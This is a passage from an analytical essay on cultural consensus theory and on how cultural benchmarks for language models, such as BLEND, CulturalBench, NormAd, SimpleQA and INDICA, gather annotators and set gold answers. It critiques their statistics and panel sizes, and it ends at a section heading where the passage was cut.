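and its eigenvalues are 2.4, 1.6, 0 and 0. The ratio is 1.5, so the check fails, as it should. For groups of $a$ and $b$ people the two nonzero eigenvalues are

$$\frac{a + b \pm \sqrt{(a-b)^2 + 0.16\,ab}}{2}.$$

With ten people the results are as follows:

| Split of ten people | First eigenvalue | Second eigenvalue | Ratio | Three-to-one check |
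|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 1.5 | fails |
| 6 and 4 | 6.4 | 3.6 | 1.8 | fails |
| 7 and 3 | 7.2 | 2.8 | 2.6 | fails |
| 8 and 2 | 8.1 | 1.9 | 4.3 | passes |
| 9 and 1 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 9.5 | passes |

With nine people from one group and one from the other, the data look like a clear case of shared culture. All the competences are positive, with an average of about 0.9. The tenth person, who knows their own group's customs perfectly, gets a competence of about 0.2 and has almost no influence on the estimated answers. On the 40 questions where the groups differ, the results leave out the minority's answers and list the person who gave them as badly informed.

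A bigger panel doesn't change the ratio, which depends only on the proportions, so a split of 90 people and 10 also gives 9.5. But it does make the minority easier to spot for a researcher who looks at the eigenvalues themselves, because the second is about 9.6 and all the later ones are zero. In real data the later ones wouldn't be zero, but a large gap after the second would still be a warning.

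Negative competences appear when groups disagree more often than they would by guessing, as political opponents do. *Cultural Mixture Modeling* (Mueller and Veinott, 2008) analysed 19 United States Senate votes that a trade union federation had picked as important. The first factor was 25 times the next, easily passing the three-to-one rule, but more than half the senators had negative values, so the theory correctly indicated no consensus. Two regions that share most of their customs but differ on some will seldom produce negative competences. Regions within one country are more likely to differ in this way, and a single national answer is most tempting when they do.

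### Aunger's objection

Aunger thinks the problem is more basic than a badly chosen ratio. He calls the search for one true description of a group "idealism", and he chose consensus theory as the best available version of it because it at least states its assumptions. He tested the theory on interviews about food avoidance with 450 people from several ethnic groups in the Ituri Forest, in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. He ran the standard analysis on different subsamples of the data, for instance leaving out the youngest people or using only some of the questions.

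Answer keys from random samples of a single ethnic group differed almost as much as keys from different ethnic groups. Some subsamples failed the check, although the other analyses passed it. A person's competence score depended on who else was in the sample, and the high scorers weren't the better schooled, the more intelligent or the recognised keepers of traditional knowledge.

This result should worry anyone who recruits a panel through one website, but Aunger only summarises the study and gives none of the figures. He also admits to breaking unwritten rules of the method, for example in how he built samples and recoded answers as missing. His random samples varied in size, and small ones would differ from one another even if the theory were true.

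His other argument doesn't depend on the Ituri data. Hot and cold classifications of food and medicine go back to Hippocrates, and people learn them from one another, so they are cultural in any ordinary sense, yet they fail the check. When Boster and Weller asked Americans, who have no such system, to sort foods into hot and cold, their answers were as consistent as those of a group that does have one. The Americans had apparently all reasoned from how spicy a food is and how warm people serve it. A set of questions can therefore produce consensus where there is no custom. This should concern test makers, because annotators facing an unfamiliar multiple-choice question will often find the same option plausible.

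Aunger would define culture as whatever people learn from others, however few of them hold it. He asks whether a belief becomes cultural when 51%, 75% or 90% of the population holds it, and the same question applies to the thresholds that benchmarks use. This dispute is partly about words, since one can accept that hot and cold beliefs are cultural and still want to know that people disagree about them. His case is stronger when he quotes a 1996 paper on kinship terms, in which Romney and other colleagues argued that the consensus gives a better estimate of what is in a person's mind than that person's own answers do. That may be true of kinship terms, but it can't be true of what a family brings to a birth.

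He instead proposes describing each group by a distribution of values, and using a single value only when data on the distribution are missing or the subject is a norm.

### Predicting the answers, and allowing more than one key

Lacy and Snodgrass (2016), in *Analyzing Cultural Consensus with Proportional Reduction in Error (PRE)*, replace the eigenvalue ratio with a test that is easier to interpret. The test measures how much better the theory's answer key and competences predict people's responses than guessing does.

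On the invented panel of nine and one, such an overall score would still look excellent. Over 100 true-or-false questions, the ten people give 1,000 responses. The majority's key correctly predicts all but the tenth person's 40 differing answers, or 96% of the total, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Even if the panel were split five and five on those 40 questions, the best single key would be right 80% of the time. Breaking the nine-and-one score down by person reveals the disagreement, because the key matches only 60% of the tenth person's responses but all of everyone else's.

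Mueller and Veinott drop the assumption of one key and use a mixture model, which assumes that respondents come from an unknown number of groups with separate keys. Their algorithm assigns people to groups, estimates each group's most likely answers, reassigns people to the group they fit best, and repeats this until little changes. They run it for one group, two groups and so on, then choose the number of groups using a statistical penalty for complexity. Without using party membership, the model sorted the senators into four groups, two of them all Republican, one all Democratic and one mostly Democratic.

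They then reanalyzed the data on the Guatemalan diseases. On contagion, the model found one group, as the original analysis had. On hot and cold medicines, it found two groups, which agreed about the treatment for 13 diseases and disagreed about the other 14. For those 14, one group tended to give hot treatments for contagious illnesses and cold ones for the rest, and the other did the reverse. Romney and colleagues had seen no coherent beliefs about hot and cold medicines, but the answers may have reflected two coherent, opposing sets of beliefs.

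The reported correlations between treatment and contagion, 0.79 in one group and −0.85 in the other, amount to little more than one piece of evidence. The 14 diseases were selected because the groups gave opposite answers on them, so if one correlation is strongly positive, the other has to be strongly negative. The study had about two dozen respondents, so the finding needs to be replicated elsewhere. Group membership was also correlated with age and number of children, so experience might explain the difference.

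*Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (Gürkan and Suchow, 2023) extends the theory to settings such as opinions about leadership, where subgroups can hold incompatible consensuses and there may be several "ground truths". Such models suit a divided country better than a majority vote does, but they need enough people from each group. If only one annotator comes from the minority, no statistical method can reliably tell whether that person's answers reflect another culture or personal eccentricity.

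### Language models as informants

*Carefully Considering Culture* (Pothugunta and Lalor, 2026) applies consensus theory directly to language-model evaluation, comparing models with people on the World Values Survey, a long-running international questionnaire about beliefs and attitudes. It divides ten countries by ethnic diversity, measured as the chance that two random residents belong to different ethnic groups. Its "single-culture" countries are Japan, Armenia, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands, and its "multi-culture" countries are Colombia, Mexico, Malaysia, Peru and the United States. The diversity figures date from around 2000, and the study uses ethnicity as a proxy for culture.

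Ten language models, none newer than 2025, answered 146 survey questions on behalf of each country, under six wordings of the prompt. That gave 60 rows of answers per country. Pothugunta and Lalor fitted one consensus model to the people and another to the 60 rows, for each of 12 subject areas, and compared two things. One is the share of questions on which the two consensus answers coincide. The other is internal agreement, measured as the first eigenvalue's share of the total:

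$$\text{difference} = \left(\frac{\lambda_1}{\sum_r \lambda_r}\right)_{\text{models}} - \left(\frac{\lambda_1}{\sum_r \lambda_r}\right)_{\text{people}}.$$

A positive difference means that the models agree among themselves more than the people do. On average it was positive in ten of the 12 areas for the multi-culture countries and in eight of the 12 for the single-culture ones. Four areas show the range:

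| Subject area | Consensus answers that coincide (multi / single) | Models' internal agreement minus people's (multi / single) |
|---|---|---|
| Religious values | 1.00 / 0.80 | +0.17 / +0.18 |
| Perceptions of corruption | 0.80 / 0.88 | +0.23 / +0.12 |
| Science and technology | 0.36 / 0.48 | +0.20 / +0.15 |
| Happiness and well-being | 0.44 / 0.36 | −0.03 / −0.31 |

The models mostly give the same answers as people on religion and corruption, but with less disagreement. On science and technology, they agree on answers that people don't give, which is worse because a developer who saw only the models' agreement would take it for confidence.

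The 60 rows come from only ten models, five from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family. Each model answered six times, once per prompt wording, at a setting that removes nearly all randomness. This seriously violates the independence assumption and would raise agreement whatever the models had learned about a country. Pothugunta and Lalor also fit the theory separately for each wording, which leaves one row per model, and found that subject area still mattered more than wording. This removes the repeated answers but not the dependence between models that share much of their training data.

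Another difficulty is that most of the prompts ask how "someone from" the country would answer, while the survey asks people about themselves. A sensible reply to the prompt is the typical answer, and models that give it will agree with each other. Researchers could measure how much of the extra agreement comes from the question by asking people in Peru to predict what other Peruvians would say and comparing the models with those predictions.

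Not all the survey questions suit the theory either. The happiness questions include how often the respondent's family went without food or medicine in the past year, which has no culturally correct answer. People in the Netherlands probably agree about it because few of them went hungry, which is the sort of consensus without a custom that Aunger described. The formula for competence also takes the absolute value of each person's score on the first factor. This removes the minus signs that revealed the divided Senate, so a respondent who consistently opposes the consensus can score as highly competent in it.

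The study therefore moderately supports the idea that models describe countries as more uniform than they are. Its statistical tests compare the two sets of countries with each other, not the models with the people. In those tests, internal agreement differed clearly in only one area, happiness and well-being.

### Comparing the shape of whole domains

*Measuring Meta-Cultural Competency*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, applies the same kind of mathematics to countries instead of people. It adopts the view of the position paper *Meta-Cultural Competence* (2025) that a model should represent how customs vary as well as particular customs. A model trained without any facts about Bhutanese breakfasts could still generate a useful question for a Bhutanese user if it represents breakfast as something that varies across cultures.

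According to MBZUAI's *Why every language model struggles with the same culture questions* (2026), an account from an AI university in Abu Dhabi, the researchers put the same question to a model about each of 170 countries and recorded the probability it gave to every possible answer. Comparing those probabilities shows which countries the model treats as alike. Two numbers calculated from the resulting map then describe a subject. Effective Rank counts how many distinct patterns there are, and the Spectral Gap Ratio measures how much countries resemble one another. Together they sort subjects into four types:

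| | Countries resemble one another | Countries differ |
|---|---|---|
| Few patterns | House numbers | Religion, with a few large blocs |
| Many patterns | Food, with shared staples and local variations | Currency |

All eight models grouped food with currency, treating Lebanese and Syrian cooking as no more alike than any two currencies. The researchers infer that models have learned national dishes as separate labels. Larger models weren't reliably better, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama did better than the 70-billion one. The largest model in the study had 70 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to the much stronger systems available by late 2026.

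The human standard for all this is weak. Eighty people, five from each of 16 world regions, ranked the nine subjects by how much they expected answers to vary between countries, but nobody measured the actual variation. The raters put national dishes near the country-specific end, close to currency, and convenience foods near the common end. So for national dishes at least, people seem to share the models' supposed mistake.

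An experiment with recipes gives the measure some practical support. GPT-4o played users based on the breakfast habits of ten volunteers, six models recommended recipes to them, and an automated judge scored 1,200 conversations. The Llama models, which had done well on the structural measure, asked better questions and suggested more suitable recipes, while the Gemma models, which were strong on factual benchmarks, did worse. Seven of the volunteers rated a sample without knowing which model had produced which, and their rankings were similar to the judge's, though they also found the recipes repetitive and clichéd.

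## What benchmark records and audits show

Cultural consensus theory can expose a divided panel only if researchers know who was on it and what each person answered. The first place to look for this information is the papers that introduce benchmarks, and four well-known ones differ widely. For BLEND, Myung and colleagues asked people from 16 countries and regions everyday questions. *CulturalBench* (Chiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,227 quiz questions about 45 countries and regions. *NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) contains 2,633 very short stories about etiquette in 75 countries, each followed by a question about whether a character behaved acceptably. *Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) contains 292,000 "rules of thumb" about everyday conduct.

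| Benchmark | Source of the gold answers | People behind a typical item | Condition for a gold answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEND | People from the country or region | Five | One person's answer is enough in the short-answer test; the multiple-choice test takes the most popular |
| CulturalBench | Nationals who grew up in the country or region | Five | Four of the five choose it |
| NormAd | An Australian guide to etiquette, which GPT-4 turned into stories | None | GPT-4 finds that story, rule and guide match |
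| Social Chemistry 101 | Residents of the United States | One | None |

### Who supplied the answers

BLEND's panels, described as "five annotators per question", differ in size and makeup. For eight countries, including the United States and Britain, Myung and colleagues recruited 40 to 119 people per country through Prolific and gave each person about 30 questions at a time. They couldn't find enough people that way for the other eight places, so they directly recruited five people for each, who answered every question. Ethiopia's five were all men under 40 and Assam's were all women, and four people on each of these two panels had master's degrees. Everyone on the Azerbaijani and West Javan panels was under 30.

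An American annotator with odd habits affects a few dozen of the 500 questions. An Ethiopian annotator with odd habits affects all of them.

A different weakness is that a good share of BLEND's "everyday knowledge" comes from people who have lived abroad. In the Prolific panels, only one of the 59 annotators for China had spent their whole life there, and more than half had a master's degree or a doctorate. Only four of the 50 annotators for Iran and two of the 40 for Indonesia had never lived elsewhere. Three of the five North Korean annotators had spent less than half their lives in North Korea, which breaks the benchmark's own residence rule. Myung and colleagues acknowledge this, and it is hard to see what else they could have done about North Korea.

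American questions also have more accepted answers, 4.38 on average compared with 2.55 for Ethiopian ones. Since any of them counts, a model has more ways to be right about the United States. This adds to the gap between 79% and 12% but can't explain much of it, because questions about Spain and North Korea have similar numbers of accepted answers (3.89 and 3.64), and the models still averaged 69% on Spain and 42% on North Korea.

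CulturalBench's annotators had to be nationals of a country who had spent most of their childhood there. For questions about particular groups, Chiu and colleagues sometimes added conditions, such as living in Wales or being Native American. The childhood requirement excludes recent immigrants but admits someone who left at 18 and has lived abroad for 40 years.

Rao and colleagues took the norms in NormAd from the Cultural Atlas, a website that Australian organisations launched to teach the Australian public about other cultures, rather than collecting them from people in each country. The Atlas's makers interviewed members of each community and had community experts and religious leaders check the entries. But a guide for outsiders covers what outsiders are likely to get wrong, and Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the Atlas gives only the dominant account of each country. They used GPT-4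 Turbo to write NormAd's stories from the entries and GPT-4 to filter them.

Crowd workers in the United States, Mexico and India then reviewed a sample of 300 items from all 75 countries and endorsed 84% of the checks. A worker in Mexico can confirm that a story about Egypt fits the rule in the guide, but has no way of knowing whether Egyptians follow the rule. The headline human accuracy of 95.6% has the same limitation. It comes from two Indian graduate students who had the relevant rule in front of them, so it measures reading comprehension. Students from the country in question judged only 36 stories, about India, China and South Korea, with a hint about the underlying value but without the rule. Their majority votes matched 91.6% of the gold answers. This is encouraging for those three countries but provides no evidence about the other 72.

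Forbes and colleagues limit their claims to English-speaking North America. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, wrote the rules of thumb after reading one-sentence situations. About 60% of the situations came from two Reddit forums for confessions and moral disputes, and the rest came from a collection of simple stories and an advice column.

### What the items treat as culture

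One BLEND question asks on which holiday all family members tend to reunite. Of the five annotators for Northern Nigeria, four named Eid and three named Christmas, so at least two named both. The short-answer test accepts either holiday, but the multiple-choice test accepts only Eid and so treats the region as simply Muslim, despite its large and politically important religious divide.

The instructions to annotators encourage short, factual answers. They say there are no wrong answers, but give an example of an unacceptable one, a sentence explaining that people finish work at two different times. An annotator may enter the two times as separate answers, but can't explain who leaves when. The instructions also warn that overusing "I don't know" may get the work rejected, which gives paid annotators a good reason to guess.

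One question in CulturalBench is what Singaporeans usually use to reserve seats, and the answer is a packet of tissues. To write such a question, a person described a custom, a language model turned the description into a question with four options, and the person revised it until another model answered it incorrectly. This method is good for finding gaps in models' cultural knowledge but poor for sampling Singaporean life, because customs that models already handle well tend to drop out and curious ones tend to stay.

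In NormAd's Egyptian example, Michael eats everything on his plate at his friend Tom's dinner party to show how much he enjoyed it. The gold answer is that this is not acceptable, because the guide recommends leaving a little food as a sign of abundance. The answer doesn't depend on how well Michael and Tom know each other, which reduces culture to a set of rules that a person either follows or breaks.

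The test also has a "neutral" label for stories that Rao and colleagues made from the norms of a different part of the world, assuming that such norms have no bearing on the country in question. In the Mexican example, Alex offers some of his lunch to a friend who turns up unexpectedly. Most Mexicans would presumably say this is socially acceptable, but the gold answer is "neutral" because the accompanying rule is about complimenting the food. The label makes sense to a reader who can see that rule. In one of the test's settings, however, the model is given only the word "Mexico", where "yes" is a sensible reply but still counts as an error.

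Forbes and colleagues illustrate their method with the situation "Punching a friend who stole from me". It yields several rules, including that injuring a person is unacceptable and that wanting revenge is OK. The researchers deliberately kept such conflicts because they create dilemmas. They also told workers to write as if explaining good conduct to a five-year-old, which helps explain why so many of the rules sound like simple lessons for children.

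BLEND and CulturalBench treat culture as knowledge, while NormAd and Social Chemistry 101 treat it mostly as preference, to use AlKhamissi and colleagues' terms.

### Discarded questions and multiple answers

Chiu and colleagues started the final check with 2,486 questions. The four-out-of-five rule removed 1,259 of them (51%) and left 1,227. Some of the rejected questions were surely bad, with overlapping options or a false premise. Others may have been good questions about customs on which people differ. The total doesn't show how many there were of each kind. The votes on the rejected questions would be more useful than the benchmark to anyone interested in cultural disagreement.

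The agreement rule also raises the human score. Chiu and colleagues report 92.6% accuracy for people and 61.5% for GPT-4o, the best model they tested. But they had already removed every question on which fewer than four of five people agreed, so people were bound to do well on the rest.

CulturalBench allows several correct answers, because annotators could tick more than one option. A question about everyday utensils in China can accept both chopsticks and spoons. But each answer needs votes from at least four of the five annotators, so an option that only two ticked counts as wrong, and in the true-or-false version of the test, a model that accepts it gets the question wrong. The benchmark can therefore record that nearly everyone in China uses two utensils, but not that some families bring clothes to a birth and others bring sweets. Papers on benchmarks easily confuse accepting several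 answers with preserving disagreement.

BLEND's multiple-choice test has much stricter rules for keeping questions than its short-answer test. Myung and colleagues removed a question for every country if any annotator in any country said it did not apply to their culture. They also dropped a question for a country when every answer had only one vote, reasoning that the country had no typical answer. Both rules make the comparison between countries cleaner, but they also remove the cases in which "what do people usually do?" is the wrong question.

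Social Chemistry 101 has no agreement rule, and most of its rules of thumb have only one annotator each, so there are no other labels to compare. Forbes and colleagues asked each worker to estimate what share of people would agree with the rule of thumb, so the dataset's measure of consensus is usually a single American's estimate.

For 400 of the rules, 50 people each made the guess. Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?*, measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is related to kappa and can handle many annotators. Alpha was −0.03, about what random answering would produce. Like kappa, alpha falls when most answers are the same, so the guesses may have agreed more than this value suggests. Even so, the result gives no reason to trust a single guess about the other rules.

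### Colombian towns in a test of facts

Auditors have also examined tests that were not designed to measure culture. SimpleQA is OpenAI's test of factual recall in language models. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced it, lists diversity of topics among the test's strengths. In *Whose Facts Count?*, Zahra, Sk. and Chung (2026) examined all 4,326 questions and found 128 about Colombia. Of these, 117 ask when a municipality was founded. A typical example is "In which year was the municipality of Sonsón, Antioquia, Colombia, founded?"

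That is one question in every 37, which makes a count of countries misleading. Zahra and colleagues count 362 questions about the Global South, or 8.4% of the test. Without Colombia, 234 remain, or 5.4%. A reader who saw only the first figure would think the test covered Latin America reasonably well, when much of that coverage comes from a single column in a register of municipalities.

The finding itself is solid. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) had already reported the same cluster, counting 119 questions. It also reported smaller clusters, including eight questions on the codes of regional transport offices in India and seven on episodes of *South Park*.

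Zahra and colleagues also say their "annotator analysis" traces the Colombian questions to one contributor, but they describe no method. Haas and colleagues note that OpenAI released no identifiers for the question writers, and say only that similar questions often seem to come from the same person. The most likely explanation, though still a guess, is that a single contributor had a list of Colombian towns and a target to meet.

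The cluster of Colombian towns undermines a claim about what SimpleQA covers far more than it undermines the test's scores. Questions that make up 2.7% of a test can change the percentage correct by at most 2.7 points. Haas and colleagues removed many more questions, 1,662 that shared a source or closely resembled another question, and the score of Gemini 2.5 Pro fell only from 55.1 to 54.4. Part of that drop may have occurred because they kept the hardest question in each group.

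### A rubric that measures very little

Zahra and colleagues also make the larger claim that SimpleQA fails structurally, because its rules admit only knowledge that someone can verify in English-language archives. They used an automated procedure to score every question from 0 to 2 on six dimensions, with higher totals meaning a greater cultural "deficit". As a check, two people independently scored 52 of the questions. The average deficit was 1.78 out of 12.

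The evidence for the larger claim is weak. The claim rests mostly on one dimension, dependence on English-language sources, which scored exactly 1 for all 4,326 questions. Zahra and colleagues conclude that every question "requires" English-language verification, but in their own rubric a score of 1 means that alternatives exist. Some do, since 72 of the source links lead to Spanish Wikipedia pages about the Colombian towns. The two human raters' scores on this dimension also varied, because their agreement had an alpha of 0.57, and alpha can't be calculated when all the scores are the same.

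Two other dimensions, on framing history around individuals and on the absence of the Global South, had alphas of −0.24 and −0.40. Even after meeting to reconcile their differences, the raters agreed on them less than they would have by chance. Zahra and colleagues say that both dimensions need more calibration, but they also call the Global South result a "conservative lower-bound", which ratings with below-chance agreement can't establish.

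Even the dimension with the best agreement gives strange results on SimpleQA. OpenAI designed this benchmark so that every question has one indisputable answer, but the automated procedure detected an assumption of a single truth in only 24% of the questions.

To show that the rubric could recognise better questions, Zahra and colleagues wrote 50 of their own about subjects such as oral traditions and contested knowledge. These had an average deficit of 0.64, against SimpleQA's 1.78, a standardised difference of 1.01, which researchers conventionally call large. Writing the comparison set and the rubric together makes a favourable result likely, and the arithmetic is worse than that. The constant dimension scored 1 for all of SimpleQA and 0 for all 50 new questions, so it accounts for 1.00 of the 1.14-point gap:

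| | SimpleQA | The authors' 50 questions | Difference | Standardised difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six dimensions | 1.78 | 0.64 | 1.14 | 1.01 |
| Without the constant dimension | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.14 | about 0.12 |

Without it, the difference is small enough to be chance.

Another test is meant to show that the problem extends beyond the Colombian cluster, with higher reported deficits for questions about the rest of the Global South than for questions about the Global North. The published numbers can't be right. Two of the three group averages are below 1, although no question in the audit scored less than 1. The three groups also add up to all 4,326 questions, although the test was supposed to exclude the 128 Colombian ones.

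None of this makes the underlying argument wrong. A test that demands one fixed answer will favour facts that somebody recorded and dated. A founding date, for example, leaves out everyone who lived around Sonsón before it was a municipality. But this follows from the test's design, and showing it didn't require a rubric. The audit's deficit scores add nothing to the argument, though its counts do.

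In the same paper, Zahra and colleagues also sampled 600 conversations associated with Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the replies of two anonymous models and vote for the better one. English accounted for 76% of the conversations, compared with an estimated 26% of the world's internet users. Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian had one conversation each. Rankings from such a site mostly reflect what English speakers like.

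### Labelling questions as culturally sensitive

In a more common kind of audit, people mark which questions in an existing test depend on culture. The best known, Global-MMLU by Singh and colleagues, found that 28% of MMLU's questions need culturally sensitive knowledge, enough to change how models rank. Zahra and colleagues cite its finding that 84.9% of the geographic questions focus on North America or Europe.

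Whether a question is labelled "culturally sensitive" depends on the annotators and on the rule for combining their answers. In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) used a smaller selection from Global-MMLU in which three to eight people had judged each question. Each person labelled the special knowledge the question needed as cultural, regional, dialect or none. Global-MMLU's documented rule treats a question as neutral only if more than half the annotators chose "none", which makes 191 of 391 questions sensitive. Thellmann and colleagues also tried using the most common label, with ties going against "none", and this made 165 sensitive. Both rules are reasonable, but 26 questions are sensitive under the first and not the second. The 28% figure would probably also change somewhat under a different rule.

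Thellmann and colleagues then collected their own labels for 500 questions that people had written in Danish, Estonian, Lithuanian, Norwegian or Swedish, such as items from Denmark's citizenship test. Three professional linguists per language each labelled 100 questions. The researchers followed good practice by calculating agreement from the original labels, before a language model helped review them for consistency.

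| Language | All three annotators agree | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Estonian | 91% | 0.83 |
| Danish | 84% | 0.25 |
| Norwegian | 65% | 0.44 |

The Danish row looks contradictory because of the same prevalence problem with kappa. Of the 300 Danish ratings, 277 were "sensitive". Thellmann and colleagues therefore attribute the low kappa mainly to the lopsided labels and give more weight to another coefficient, which is 0.88.

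That is a little generous. The published totals are enough to work out how the votes fell:

| Danish annotators who called the question sensitive | Questions |
|---|---|
| Three | 82 |
| Two | 15 |
| One | 1 |
| None | 2 |

Of the 18 questions that at least one annotator considered neutral, all three agreed on only two. The Danish labels reliably show that a citizenship test is full of Danish culture, which was not in doubt, but they are almost useless for identifying the neutral questions.

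The Norwegian labels are weaker for most purposes, despite their higher kappa. Thirty-five of the 100 depended on a single vote, and Thellmann and colleagues advise particular caution with them.

Annotators found it harder to agree on the type of knowledge than on its presence. On 23 of the 500 questions, the three annotators chose three different types. The three Danish annotators labelled 85 questions as regional knowledge and 6 as cultural, while the three Swedish annotators labelled 2 as regional and 52 as cultural. The two sets of questions came from different tests, so the questions themselves may differ, or the two groups may have interpreted "regional" and "cultural" differently. To find out which, the same people would have to label both sets.

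### Effects on the ranking of models

Removing or isolating sensitive questions would matter less if the same models still ranked highest. Thellmann and colleagues tested 29 models and used Kendall's tau to measure how similarly two tests ranked them. Tau is 1 if both tests put every pair of models in the same order and 0 if they disagree on half the pairs. Within translated MMLU, tau between the sensitive and neutral questions was between 0.91 and 0.94, depending on the language, so only about 12 to 18 of the 406 pairs changed order.

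This qualifies Global-MMLU's finding without contradicting it. Rankings do change on the sensitive questions, but in these five languages they change little.

They change more when the test comes from the country itself. Thellmann and colleagues compared translated MMLU with seven sets of questions written locally, three of which show the range:

| Local test | Tau with translated MMLU | Models in both top fives |
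|---|---|---|
| Swedish university entrance and professional exams | 0.89 | 5 |
| Danish citizenship test | 0.82 | 3 |
| Open questions about Swedish people and events | 0.51 | 3 |

A tau of 0.51 means that the two tests rank about one in four pairs of models in opposite order. The higher figures are less impressive than they look, because the models ranged from under 2 billion parameters to 70 billion or more, and a very large model beats a very small one on nearly any test. A developer choosing between two good models cares about the top of the ranking, where the Danish test and translated MMLU had only three of their top five models in common.

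To deal with this, Thellmann and colleagues checked whether the translated score helped predict the local one after accounting for a model's size and its reading comprehension in the language. It clearly did for four of the seven local tests, including a Norwegian broadcaster's quiz full of local culture. The evidence was fragile for two others, and the translated score did not detectably help for the seventh, a set of questions about Swedish people and events. A translated exam can therefore still be useful when the local test has a lot of cultural content. Its usefulness seems to depend on how much the local test overlaps with what MMLU covers. However, the Swedish questions were also the only ones without multiple-choice options, so the format may explain some of the mismatch.

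A ranking can be stable even when the scores are unfair. If every model scored 30 points lower on Ethiopia than on the United States, tau would still be 1 because the models would be in the same order for both countries.

### Missing information about annotators

Forbes and colleagues did not include the annotators' demographics in the public release of Social Chemistry 101. Galarnyk and colleagues had to write to the dataset's creators to learn the gender, age and income of the 100 people behind the 400 heavily annotated rules. They then tested which annotators' guesses about public opinion the models most resembled. All 11 models, none newer than 2024, came closest to annotators under 40. Galarnyk and colleagues also report a lean towards the better-off, but this is less consistent, since eight models came closest to annotators earning $75,000 to $100,000 and three to those earning under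 $30,000. With only 100 annotators, some of these groups must be small.

BLEND reports much more, including tables of gender, age, education and length of residence for every panel, and the number of votes for every answer. The files don't link the demographics to the votes, so nobody can check whether older Greeks answered differently from younger ones, or run consensus theory on the panels. The tables also omit religion, which would help in interpreting the answers of the Northern Nigerians who named Christmas.

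Definitions of culture are often as thin as the records. A 2024 survey by Adilazuarda and colleagues sorted research on language models and culture by the proxies researchers used for culture. Rao and colleagues follow the survey and call etiquette their proxy. Myung and colleagues quote an earlier definition of culture as the way of life of a specific group, and note that most research studies culture at the national level. Neither choice is unreasonable, but readers have to infer from the recruitment rules which "specific group" a score is about.

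Better records would help with much of this, but not with the smallest panels. Ethiopia's five annotators are all young, highly educated men. If they all give the same answer, nobody can tell from the records whether Ethiopians in general agree or only people like them do, without asking other Ethiopians.

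## Comparing annotators within and between countries

To test whether five people can represent their country, researchers can ask more people the same questions, both there and in other countries. Madhusudan and colleagues did this across the regions of India for INDICA, and other teams have collected answers from as many as 87 countries. How much cultural difference researchers find depends heavily on which questions they use, how they match answers and how many people answer each question.

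### Five regions of India

Twenty-five people, five in each region, supplied all of INDICA's answers, and each person answered all 611 questions. The questions came in 41 forms that took 20 to 67 minutes each, so each person worked somewhere between 14 and 46 hours and was paid $8 an hour.

The headline result is that only 39.4% of questions produced agreement across all five regions. A reader might take this to mean 39.4% of the 515 questions that the benchmark kept. It is actually 52 of the 132 questions for which every region had a gold answer, meaning that at least four of the five people in each region agreed. The same data can support very different percentages:

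| Questions counted | All five regions agree | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Those with a gold answer in every region | 52 of 132 | 39.4% |
| All those the benchmark kept | 52 of 515 | 10.1% |
| All those the participants answered | 52 of 611 | 8.5% |
| Appendix count, after human review | 49 of 106 | 46.2% |
| Appendix count, before human review | 75 of 106 | 70.8% |

The first figure is the most sensible of the top three, because a region without a gold answer can't agree or disagree with anyone. But the paper's breakdown by subject uses a different calculation, dividing by every question kept in a subject, even if a region has no gold answer for it. As a result, even the subject with the highest agreement, traffic and transport, is at 22.6% (12 of 53 questions), well below the supposed average of 39.4%. Festivals and rituals has the lowest agreement, at 1.8% (2 of 109), but this figure doesn't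 show how often the regions celebrated differently and how often one of them had no gold answer.

The appendix counts cover 2,540 region-question pairs, or 508 questions, and the paper doesn't explain why they differ from the counts in the main text.

The gap between the last two rows of the table comes from a change in the rule for matching answers. Madhusudan and colleagues first had GPT-4o compare the regions' answers and report agreement if any idea from one region matched any idea from another. Human reviewers then applied a stricter rule, under which "silk" and "silk and cotton" are different answers to a question about auspicious fabrics. They removed 26 of the 75 cases in which GPT-4o had reported agreement among all five regions, and added none. Madhusudan and colleagues interpret the removals as cases where GPT-4o overestimated consensus. Some surely were, but GPT-4o was also following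 a looser rule, under which a region that wears silk agrees with one that wears silk and cotton.

Either rule can be right, depending on the question. A tailor deciding what to stock needs the strict one, while a guest wondering whether silk is a safe choice needs the loose one. But the choice of rule moves the result from 46% to as much as 71%, and the paper's abstract gives only the result under the strict rule.

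Other decisions also increase the apparent difference. Festival names had to match exactly, so Pongal in the South and Lohri in the North count as different although both are harvest festivals. Requiring all five regions to agree is a much stricter test than requiring agreement between two. Pairs of regions agreed on 60.1% (South and East) to 68.3% (North and Central) of questions. Splitting India into ten regions would lower the all-region figure further, even if customs stayed the same.

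Some decisions have the opposite effect. The 132 questions leave out the most disputed customs, which failed the agreement rule in at least one region. They also include some questions about law, although the makers meant to exclude government policy. One of the eight published examples is about whether vehicles may have tinted windows, and it is the only one on which all five regions agree.

Chance in drawing the panels can't explain the 39.4%. If the regions didn't differ and 80% of people everywhere gave the same answer to a question, five panels that each reached a gold answer would all reach the same one about 96% of the time. So either the regions differ or the strict matching makes them appear to, and probably both are true.

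### Disagreement inside each region

Madhusudan and colleagues conclude that "Cultural commonsense is not national—it is regional", but their data support only the first half of that claim. Across 611 questions and five regions, a region reached a gold answer in only 1,630 of 3,055 cases (53%). In the other 1,425, a regional label would hide differences among the answers just as a national one does.

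A better test of the claim would compare pairs of people. If two people from the South gave the same answer 60% of the time, but a person from the South and one from the East did so 40% of the time, region would matter a lot. If the second figure were 57%, region would hardly matter. The 15,275 raw answers would allow this comparison, but the paper reduces each region's answers to a gold answer before comparing regions.

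The paper also reads too much into differences between the panels. The West India panel reached a gold answer on 69% of the 515 questions and the East India panel on only 54%, which the paper takes as a sign that the East is more diverse. One unusual person could produce most of that gap. If every member gives the region's usual answer 80% of the time, a panel of five meets the four-of-five rule on 74% of questions. If one member instead gives the usual answer only half the time, the figure drops to 61%. One member's habits affect every question, as on BLEND's panel for Ethiopia.

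### How models did on the Indian questions

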